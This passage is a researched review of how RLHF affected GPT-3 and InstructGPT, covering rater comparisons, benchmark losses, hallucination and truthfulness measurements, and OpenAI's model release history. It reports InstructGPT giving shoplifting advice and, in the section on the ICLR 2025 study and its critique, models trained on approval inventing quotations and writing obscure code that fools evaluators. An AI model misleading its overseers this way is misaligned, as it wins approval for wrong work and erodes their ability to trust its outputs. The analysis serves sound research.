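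Raters scored the resulting models above plain GPT-3, about level with few-shot-prompted GPT-3, and below the SFT model. More training would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the datasets' contents. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

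InstructGPT's win rates of 78% and 79% are weak evidence that reinforcement learning helped, because the SFT model beat the same opponents without it. They are better evidence that it helps to collect data resembling what users ask. The comparison also favored InstructGPT because it used customer prompts. Someone who mainly needed to classify texts might have found FLAN more useful.

### Possible biases in the comparison

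The test prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, who had learned to write plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues' example of a typical GPT-3 prompt is instead a numbered list of boys' names that stops after Alfred and Theo, leaving the model to add more. Because prompts written for InstructGPT would probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

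The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than before. This rules out the idea that raters preferred InstructGPT only because GPT-3 was given prompts in an unfamiliar style. It does not show how GPT-3 would compare if an expert spent days refining a prompt for one task. The few-shot prompt was the best of four candidates from two hours of work, and a longer search might well have lowered the 71% figure.

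A second problem is that the raters who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT merely because it had learned their personal habits. But a separate group of raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

The result is therefore unlikely to reflect the tastes of a few individuals. But OpenAI found both groups of raters through the same two companies. Neither group included the customers who had written the prompts, and the researchers note that a rater who sees only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. Raters also couldn't see what happened afterwards, such as whether an advertisement sold anything or advice turned out well.

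OpenAI used the reward model's scores in the comparison as well as in training, to choose which version of the SFT model to test, which few-shot prompt to use, and which versions of the FLAN and T0 models to keep. Any resulting bias should mostly have been against InstructGPT, because the reward model had learned to predict raters' choices and selecting by its scores should have produced stronger baselines.

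The researchers used scores from human raters to select versions of the PPO models. Those scores are closer to the final test than a reward model's predictions are, so this gave InstructGPT a small advantage over its opponents. That advantage is unlikely to account for a win rate of 73%, let alone 85%.

None of these checks replaces an independent replication of the experiment. Ouyang and colleagues state in the checklist in the conference version of their paper that they did not release the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. Other laboratories can test the method on their own models, but they cannot rerun OpenAI's comparison.

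### Losses on other tests

Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, a side effect the researchers call an "alignment tax". The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
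| DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The PPO model scored about a third lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and even further below it on translation. Mixing the original training text into PPO training (PPO-ptx) recovered most of both losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. On DROP, the SFT model already showed nearly all of the loss, and the mixing recovered little of it. With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx regained some of the lost skill, scoring 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3 and matching GPT-3 on SQuADv2.

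Some scores fell, but both kinds of reinforcement learning improved the score on RTE. The losses were on tasks that OpenAI's customers seldom requested, which is why raters could prefer a model even when it scored lower on these tests.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to preserve GPT-3's abilities in the 1.3-billion-parameter model by increasing the KL penalty on its distance from the original GPT-3. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the losses in ability remained, and the reward fell sharply. Staying close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts evidently does not guarantee that a model keeps its skill at translation. Continued training on GPT-3's original training text directly trains the model to keep predicting such text well.

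In the same experiments, raters gave poor scores to models trained with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0 or 2.0, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Gao's team had found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The two results are compatible if the model with no penalty was trained for too long.

InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3, including harmful ones. When told to use biased and offensive language, InstructGPT received a higher automatic toxicity score (0.400) than GPT-3 (0.285). When told to be respectful, it scored lower than GPT-3 (0.196 versus 0.233), and with neither instruction the two scored almost the same. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

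The paper includes an example of this. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of other questions, including one about winning back a former girlfriend. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice on stealing. This was an improvement by the standard of doing what the user asked, and the raters' training instructions had put helpfulness first.

### What the training cost

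Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally, and about half of the time was spent on further training with GPT-3's original text. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. A small model that raters prefer is also cheaper to run than a larger one.

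The computing figures do not include the raters' work. The researchers say that collecting the data cost only a fraction of what it cost to train GPT-3, but they did not publish the amount. In the project on summaries, reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days, and raters spent thousands of hours in addition.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that fine-tuning had little scope to teach GPT-3 new abilities because it used so little computation and data. One way to think of the process is that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. This fits the view of RLHF as reweighting existing outputs. So does the success of the few-shot prompt, which closed nearly half of the gap without changing any parameters.

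### Results from another laboratory

In April 2022, three months after OpenAI announced its results, Anthropic published a similar experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Some of the Anthropic researchers had earlier helped OpenAI develop GPT-3, but the experiment used different models and raters from OpenAI's, and a simpler procedure.

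Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. Those asked to test helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so that the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) could learn what to avoid. Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, giving them much less direction than OpenAI had given its raters.

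The procedure did not include training on human demonstrations. Anthropic started with a model it had trained to behave as if a fixed prompt always came before the conversation. Bai and colleagues describe this training as much more like simple prompting than supervised learning. Their comparison therefore resembles the one between InstructGPT and GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and demonstrations cannot explain the improvement.

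Crowdworkers preferred the models trained with RLHF to the starting model. Retraining about once a week on comparisons of the newest models' outputs improved the results further. In another test, crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks, and that nobody in that test was trying to make the model fail.

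Anthropic's results on standard tests were better than OpenAI's. RLHF hurt small models badly, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on average when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same when it contained some. Anthropic got these results without mixing in the original training text. Training on conversations also improved the programming scores of models that had already been fine-tuned on code.

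The laboratories' results differ partly because they chose different tests. Anthropic's average did not include SQuADv2, DROP or translation, where OpenAI's models lost most. On HellaSwag, the only test in that average that OpenAI also used, Anthropic's larger models improved, while OpenAI's plain PPO model, which was larger still, declined. The choice of tests and model size therefore do not fully explain the difference. Anthropic's larger models did worse than their base versions on only one test in the average, TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

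Bai and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to release a model without this kind of training. Their experiment is evidence that raters prefer a large model trained with RLHF to one that is only prompted, and that the training causes no general loss of ability. But they did not train a model on demonstrations, so the experiment cannot show whether the same effort spent on writing good answers would have worked as well.

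## Measurements of fabrication and truthfulness

Raters prefer InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, but raters also miss errors, so their preference is only weak evidence that the outputs are more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues decided that they could not measure a model's honesty, because that would require comparing what it states with what it believes, and they had no way to find out what GPT-3 believes. Instead, they used two tests of truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements are true. The first counted invented details in answers that should have come from a supplied text, and the second used questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers concede that these tests capture only a small part of truthfulness.

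### Invented details in answers based on a text

In a closed-domain task, such as summarising an article or answering a question about it, the answer should use only information in the prompt. Raters marked whether each output for these tasks contained a hallucination, meaning information that was not in the supplied text. They found hallucinations in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.

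The fall from 41% to 21% applies only to summaries, questions about a supplied text and requests to extract information, which together made up 8.7% of the customer prompts used for the reward model. It does not cover open questions, which a model has to answer from what it learned in training and which made up another 12.4%. The measure also counts outputs rather than individual errors, so a long summary with one invented name counts the same as one that is invented throughout.

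Closed-domain tasks are relatively easy to check because the rater has the source text and only needs to read it carefully, whereas checking a biography written from memory requires research. A halved error rate is therefore more convincing here than it would be for open questions.

### Did RLHF undo part of the gain?

The comparison with GPT-3 measures supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning together. In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI also gave results for the SFT models, combining all three model sizes:

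| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with invented details, closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The announcement puts InstructGPT's hallucination rate at 17.2%, while the paper puts it at 21%. Neither explains the difference.

The first row shows that the InstructGPT models invented details more than twice as often as the SFT models, and some readers have concluded from it that RLHF made hallucination worse. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 3,196 test prompts had the same mix of tasks as the reward model's data, about 280 of them were closed-domain. With 280 outputs from each kind of model, a gap of 9.4 percentage points would be more than three standard errors.

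It is less certain that reinforcement learning caused the increase. As in the preference comparison, the SFT models tested were not the ones that reinforcement learning started from, so the results do not compare the same models before and after it.

Length may also explain part of the gap. Most of the SFT demonstrations were short, and RLHF tends to make outputs longer. Suppose every sentence has a 4% chance of containing an invented detail, whichever model writes it. A two-sentence answer would then contain one 7.8% of the time, and an answer of between four and five sentences 17.2% of the time. The model with longer answers would score much worse despite having the same error rate per sentence. Ouyang and colleagues suspected something similar in their toxicity tests, where the SFT model was the least toxic but also wrote the least coherent continuations. They suggest it may have produced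 very short or degenerate text, which leaves little room for toxic language or invented details.

Another test, QuAC, gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning made the models less faithful to a text. The model answers questions about a passage, with instructions to reply "I don't know" if the passage does not contain the answer. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, the SFT model scored 45.2, the PPO-ptx model 41.6 and the plain PPO model 34.5, compared with 42.6 for GPT-3. But the score depends on how closely an answer's words match a reference answer, so a correct answer with extra words also loses points.

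The true gap may also be larger than the reported one. If RLHF makes a model's inventions more convincing, raters will miss more of them, and InstructGPT's measured rate will be too low.

SFT's good performance here is consistent with Schulman's argument that imitation teaches models to fabricate and that reinforcement learning can correct this. His argument is about facts that the person writing a demonstration knows but the model has not learned. In a closed-domain task, the writer and the model both have the same text, so a good demonstration teaches the model to stick to it.

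Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model overall, even though the SFT model made up information less often. Closed-domain tasks were a small share of the requests, so the other tasks could explain this preference on their own. A rater might also choose a fuller summary despite one unsupported detail.

### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model that repeats what people often write will get many of them wrong. The two training steps switch roles on this test. In OpenAI's combined figures, the SFT models did no better than GPT-3, while the InstructGPT models scored almost twice as high.

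Because an uninformative answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true, the researchers also recorded how many answers were both true and informative. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt began with six example questions and answers. Language models trained for the task graded the answers.

| Model | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
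|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% | 0.3% |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

The SFT model gave true answers far more often than GPT-3, but nearly half of them were uninformative. It had mostly learned to avoid saying anything false. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both true and informative, which is harder to achieve and more useful than only avoiding false statements.

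Larger models were more truthful only after fine-tuning. From the smallest model to the largest, GPT-3's answers were true 31%, 22% and 28% of the time, and InstructGPT's were true 30%, 48% and 71% of the time. This fits the view that RLHF reweights answers a model can already produce, since a small model may have fewer correct answers for RLHF to make more likely.

The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size, at 29.7% against 31.2%, and Ouyang and colleagues report the same exception in human ratings. The method as a whole did not cause this, since the smallest PPO model, trained without the original web text, gave true answers 54.6% of the time. Mixing in that text lowered truthfulness by 25 percentage points at the smallest size, 11 at the middle size and 4 at the largest. This may be because further training to predict web pages also reinforces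 the misconceptions on them, and because a large model can more easily learn both tasks.

The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. When this instruction came before the six examples, the largest PPO model's false answers fell from 24.5% to 5.6%, and its true and informative answers fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. Assuming the instruction's only effect was to make the model withhold answers, the model withheld about 77% of its wrong answers and 22% of its right ones. This is much better than withholding at random and supports Schulman's claim that language models have some ability to estimate what they know.

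This ability was not reliable. The same prompt raised the PPO-ptx model's rate of false answers from 29% to 39%, although the model did well with the instruction alone. GPT-3 still gave false answers 56% of the time when told to be certain.

TruthfulQA is harder for GPT-3 than for a typical model because its creators picked some of the questions because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly. On the remaining questions, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's advantage was only a couple of percentage points smaller. They call the improvement in human ratings small but significant, which is more cautious than the automatic scores might suggest, though they also state that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

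Resisting a popular myth is different from recalling an obscure fact, such as a stranger's birthday. There is less evidence on recall, and it is less encouraging. TriviaQA, which measures factual knowledge, was the one test on which Anthropic's larger models scored worse after RLHF.

### Fluent answers to false premises

Neither test would catch InstructGPT's answer about eating socks after meditating, because the prompt supplies no text to check it against and eating socks is not a popular misconception. Besides the theory about the brain's altered state, the answer suggests that a sock might replace energy spent on meditating or give the meditator a new sensory experience. After its remark about the lack of hard evidence, it leaves the decision to the individual.

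Given the same question, GPT-3 wrote a mock dialogue in which eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment, which tastes of smelly feet. This is just as false, but few people would mistake it for information. InstructGPT's answer reads like a balanced encyclopaedia entry, with a range of views and proper caution about evidence. The caution makes it more misleading because it implies that somebody has proposed the theories and that science has yet to confirm them.

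InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin is a different failure. GPT-3 claimed that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball would bounce off. Compared with that answer, InstructGPT's would score as more truthful but not much more informative on a test like TruthfulQA.

Ouyang and colleagues chose both prompts to illustrate mistakes, so the examples don't show how often such mistakes happen. They also point out that they had not prompted GPT-3 to answer questions, which makes it look less knowledgeable than it is. They expected that collecting training prompts designed to cause these mistakes would greatly reduce them.

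### Which quality raters put first

Raters prioritized helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training a model to withhold help would have required difficult decisions about when it should do so. They left those decisions for later work.

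The change in instructions affects how much the results can show about truth. The reward model learned mainly from judgments in which raters could prefer a helpful answer to a more truthful one, so InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA did not come from training that put truth first, and they might have been larger with a different instruction. The people who gave the final preference ratings had been told to take truth seriously, so those ratings should not be dismissed as measuring only how appealing the answers were, although the instruction could only affect errors that the raters noticed.

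It also limits what we can infer from the socks answer. A rater looking for helpfulness might prefer several paragraphs of theories to a flat statement that nobody should eat socks. The researchers instead attribute the answer to the shortage of false premises in the training prompts, and either explanation would fit.

### Accuracy and confidence can move in opposite directions

A model's answers can become more accurate while its probabilities become less useful for predicting its mistakes. The second change occurred in OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), whose calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened with reinforcement learning.

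RLHF can make a model more accurate but less well calibrated, as an invented example shows. A model answers 100 questions with two options each. It always gives one option a probability of 70%, and that option is right on 70 of the questions, so the model is well calibrated. If it draws its answers at random from these probabilities, it gets 58 right on average (70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3). If RLHF then raises the probability of the more probable option to 98% on every question, the model gets about 69 right, because it chooses that option more often. But it is no longer well calibrated, because it makes about 31 mistakes when a probability of 98% suggests two.

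In this case, people who read only the answers would see an improvement, but those who use the probabilities to decide which answers to check would be worse off. This loss does not necessarily affect doubts that the model expresses in words, since raters can reward or discourage those directly.

### Approval without correctness

OpenAI's tests compared finished models and relied partly on raters to find errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) instead used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could measure both how often people approved outputs and how often those outputs were correct.

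In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Both models learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with PPO.

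The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments (the "task-specific" reward), and the other on the public votes in Chatbot Arena (the "general" reward). They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude substitute correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's.

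Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
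|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In the first row, the evaluators finished with an error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

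In the earlier worked example, guessing was the better strategy if raters caught fewer than about 37% of errors. According to the last column, the share of errors that evaluators caught on the question task fell from above that threshold (59% and 53%) to below it (35% and 30%).

The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540), so the increase in errors was not simply due to less care. The increase was also widespread, as between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting.

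The outputs suggest how the models misled evaluators. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. Its arguments were more consistent after RLHF. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and the statistics persuaded an evaluator. The programs became harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, but it passed every test the evaluator tried.

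When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The researchers conclude that flaws in the reward caused the misleading behaviour, and that ordinary RLHF can produce it without anyone intending it.

### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the claim that the training was ordinary. They had planned to build on the experiment and first ran its code for the question task with the general reward. As in the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

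The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. They could therefore give a high score to an argument that sounded right, but had little basis for checking whether it was correct. The original paper mentions neither limitation.

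Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passage available to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer texts, and had it reason step by step before answering. This time, the higher reward reflected better answers. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50% even as the reward rose.

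Their explanation is not fully secure either. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing passage, but when they removed the passage again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The new model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have made some difference. The comparison does establish that access to the passage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. It also makes the original study's control less informative, since a reward for true correctness supplies the information that the other rewards lacked.

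The re-examination covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the programming model. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

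That version includes a reply from the original authors, who stand by their conclusion. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and they cite earlier experiments in which judges could not see the full text. They also describe intention as a matter of degree and call their system a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. A commenter on the post objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural, and that later papers had cited it on that understanding.

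The reply is reasonable about human limits but less convincing about the experiment. The study's evaluators had three minutes and could at least search the passage for a quotation. A reward model with no passage cannot check a quotation, and a language model given a tenth of the passage can often only guess. The question task is therefore poor evidence about RLHF with adequate information. The programming result remains open to doubt, but it has not failed a retest. Chandna and colleagues accept the broader point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

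For GPT-3, the importance of the missing passage depends on the task. InstructGPT's reward model received the whole prompt along with the output, so when the task was to summarize a text or answer a question about it, the model had the information needed to detect invented details, though it may not have used that information well. When the prompt is an open question about an obscure person, it contains no evidence, and the reward model may well lack the facts. Much like the reward models that never received the passage, it can then score a confident invention as highly as the truth.

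## What GPT-3's release history says about the cause of its success

GPT-3 succeeded in at least three ways. It changed what AI researchers worked on, it sold as a paid service, and its descendant ChatGPT reached the general public. These successes came at different times and from models trained differently, so release dates can rule out some explanations that rater comparisons cannot.

Brown and colleagues published GPT-3 in May 2020 as a base model, so RLHF cannot explain the attention it first drew. In at least one case, GPT-3's success influenced work on RLHF. Paul Christiano writes in the comments on his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed. Christiano believes that Schulman's team went on to build ChatGPT.

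### Which models had RLHF

OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs send prompts to a model and receive its text. The table lists the main models in order of release. Most of the training details come from OpenAI's documentation, as summarised in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

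| Model | Release | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | June 2020, on the API | – | None |
| Early instruction model | January 2021, in beta | GPT-3 | Demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | Default from January 2022 | GPT-3 | Demonstrations and top-rated samples |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Demonstrations and top-rated samples |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |
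| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model | Example dialogues, then PPO against reward models |

The date for text-davinci-002 is the least certain, as it comes from FindAIList, a directory of AI products.

The table omits the PPO models that raters preferred to GPT-3 in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment because OpenAI seems never to have sold them in that form. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, and said it had trained them with RLHF. In a footnote, it added that customers were getting updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method".

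OpenAI later called this method FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". Raters scored sampled outputs for overall quality, and the model learned to imitate those that scored 7 out of 7, along with answers that people had written. FeedME uses human ratings but no reward model or PPO, so by the usual definition it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

It can still change the sampling distribution in much the same way as RLHF. Let π(y) be the probability that an earlier model produces output y, and a(y) the probability that a rater gives it a 7. The samples that pass the test then have the distribution

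s(y) = π(y) · a(y) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for the ideal RLHF solution with a(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β). Suppose a model writes a bare outline of a frog story 60% of the time, a competent story 30% of the time and a lively one 10% of the time, and that raters give these a 7 in 5%, 20% and 60% of cases. Among the samples that pass, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%.

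The ratio of the lively story's probability to the outline's has risen by a factor of 12, because the story is 12 times as likely to get a 7. A single round of selection cannot raise it further. In RLHF, a small β can make this factor very large, and PPO keeps drawing new samples from the changed model and scoring them.

### Customers before RLHF

GPT-3 was already in wide commercial use by March 2021. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. One customer used it to summarise feedback from surveys and help-desk tickets, another to write dialogue for a virtual character, and the search company Algolia to answer questions from news archives.

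These are a company's own figures from a promotional post, and they measure use rather than profit or satisfaction. But they show that people were building products on GPT-3 twenty months before text-davinci-003, the first model in the table with PPO. The early instruction model had been available for about two months and may have produced some of the 4.5 billion words. This doesn't change the conclusion, because Ouyang and colleagues say that model was trained by supervised learning on some of their demonstrations.

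GPT-3's weakness at following instructions evidently did not stop these customers. OpenAI told developers to "program" the model by showing it a few examples, and a few-shot prompt closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, as judged by raters. A developer can work on a prompt for days because it may then be used a million times. Someone who types a single request has no reason to do that work, so we should expect RLHF to matter more for a public chatbot than for a service sold to programmers.

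Human feedback may have increased paid use of GPT-3 from January 2022, when OpenAI made its instruction models the default. But those models were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on how the change affected sales.

### The mistake about text-davinci-002

In 2022, many people mistakenly believed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. The best-known result was an essay on the forum LessWrong called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", which described how the model kept giving much the same response where many different ones would do.

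The essay's author then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, by 23 November 2022. The author had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned whether it was trained with RLHF. OpenAI's index of its models later confirmed that text-davinci-002 was a FeedME model. The index also made the name GPT-3.5 public. Until then, few people outside the company knew that text-davinci-002 came from a newer base model than GPT-3.

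So a model can lose variety without PPO. The correction adds that RLHF seems to cause the same problem in other models, which agrees with what Kirk's team later measured in summaries. RLHF may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. A reader reports in the comments that Jan Leike, who led the work at OpenAI, told them the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned its effects from their samples. OpenAI has not published the samples, so outsiders can't check.

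A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, accuses the company of deceiving readers for ten months of 2022. One commenter denies that OpenAI explicitly lied, but agrees that its documentation was easy to misread and that individual researchers did more than the organisation to correct the confusion. The January announcement supports this milder view, because its footnote disclosed that the method was different, but a reader of the main text would have concluded that customers were getting RLHF.

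The mistake also affects older evidence. In 2022, some people compared GPT-3 with text-davinci-002 and credited RLHF with the difference, which actually came from a new base model and supervised fine-tuning.

### Tests of the released models

The change from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is the closest thing to a public test of RLHF on GPT-3 models. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two soon after the release. Scale had an interest in a favorable comparison because it had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, but it also reported some unfavorable results.

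In one experiment, text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003 each labeled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 was right 87.2% of the time and text-davinci-002 91.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With no examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as good as the older model had been with four. We would expect this pattern if RLHF mostly saves users the work of writing a careful prompt.

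Text-davinci-003 was also much better at rhyme and metre, and its outputs were about 65% longer for the same prompts. When Scale asked for one-sentence summaries, it averaged 42 words against 23. Scale's raters preferred its explanations of its labels about 75% of the time in a sample of 100, but given how raters respond to length, some of that preference may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

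Ye and colleagues at Fudan University ran a much larger comparison, testing six models on 21 datasets of standard language tasks. They found that text-davinci-003 scored about the same as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on a few, including sentiment classification. They conclude that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like without directly improving its performance.

Their results on SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about passages, suggest a more specific interpretation. The score is F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer.

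| Model | No examples in the prompt | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base model) | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| text-davinci-001 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 66.8 | 89.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (the ChatGPT model) | 55.3 | 80.7 |

Without examples, text-davinci-003 was 12 points behind its predecessor. With three examples it was 7 points ahead, and the share of its answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 43% to 78%. The model could still find the answer but needed examples of the expected format. Ye and colleagues give this explanation for gpt-3.5-turbo, which tends to lose points by replying in complete sentences that contain the right phrase plus extra words. A person asking a question would usually be happy with a complete sentence, so part of the apparent loss comes from flawed scoring.

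The numbers warrant some caution. Ye's team tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset, text-davinci-001 and 002 on up to 1,000, and the two newest models on all the examples. Scores for prompts that contained no examples also had a spread of around 10 points for most models, apparently because they depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

Another kind of test measures whether a model handles language as people do. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared an original, an instruction-tuned and an RLHF-trained version of GPT-3 on psycholinguistic tasks covering subject–verb agreement, sentence acceptability and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version's answers, including its mistakes, were significantly closer to those of human participants. Its uncertainty was also closely tied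 to how much the participants differed from one another.

That last result is surprising because Santurkar's team found that text-davinci-003 often gave a single opinion a probability above 99%. Both findings can be true if the model's probabilities are somewhat less extreme on items people disagree about, but still far too extreme overall. The result is also hard to attribute to RLHF. The only RLHF-trained davinci model in OpenAI's public line was text-davinci-003, which descends from a different base model than the original GPT-3. If that was the version tested, the comparison mixes the effect of RLHF with that of the new base.

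### Size and training on code

Size is the most obvious explanation for GPT-3's early success, since the model was far larger than its predecessors and had no other training to set it apart, but it does not explain ChatGPT's success over GPT-3. OpenAI sold gpt-3.5-turbo at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, and Ye and colleagues suspect that gpt-3.5-turbo was the smaller model. Raters in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment also preferred a small InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3. A large base model could still have been necessary for the fine-tuning to work.

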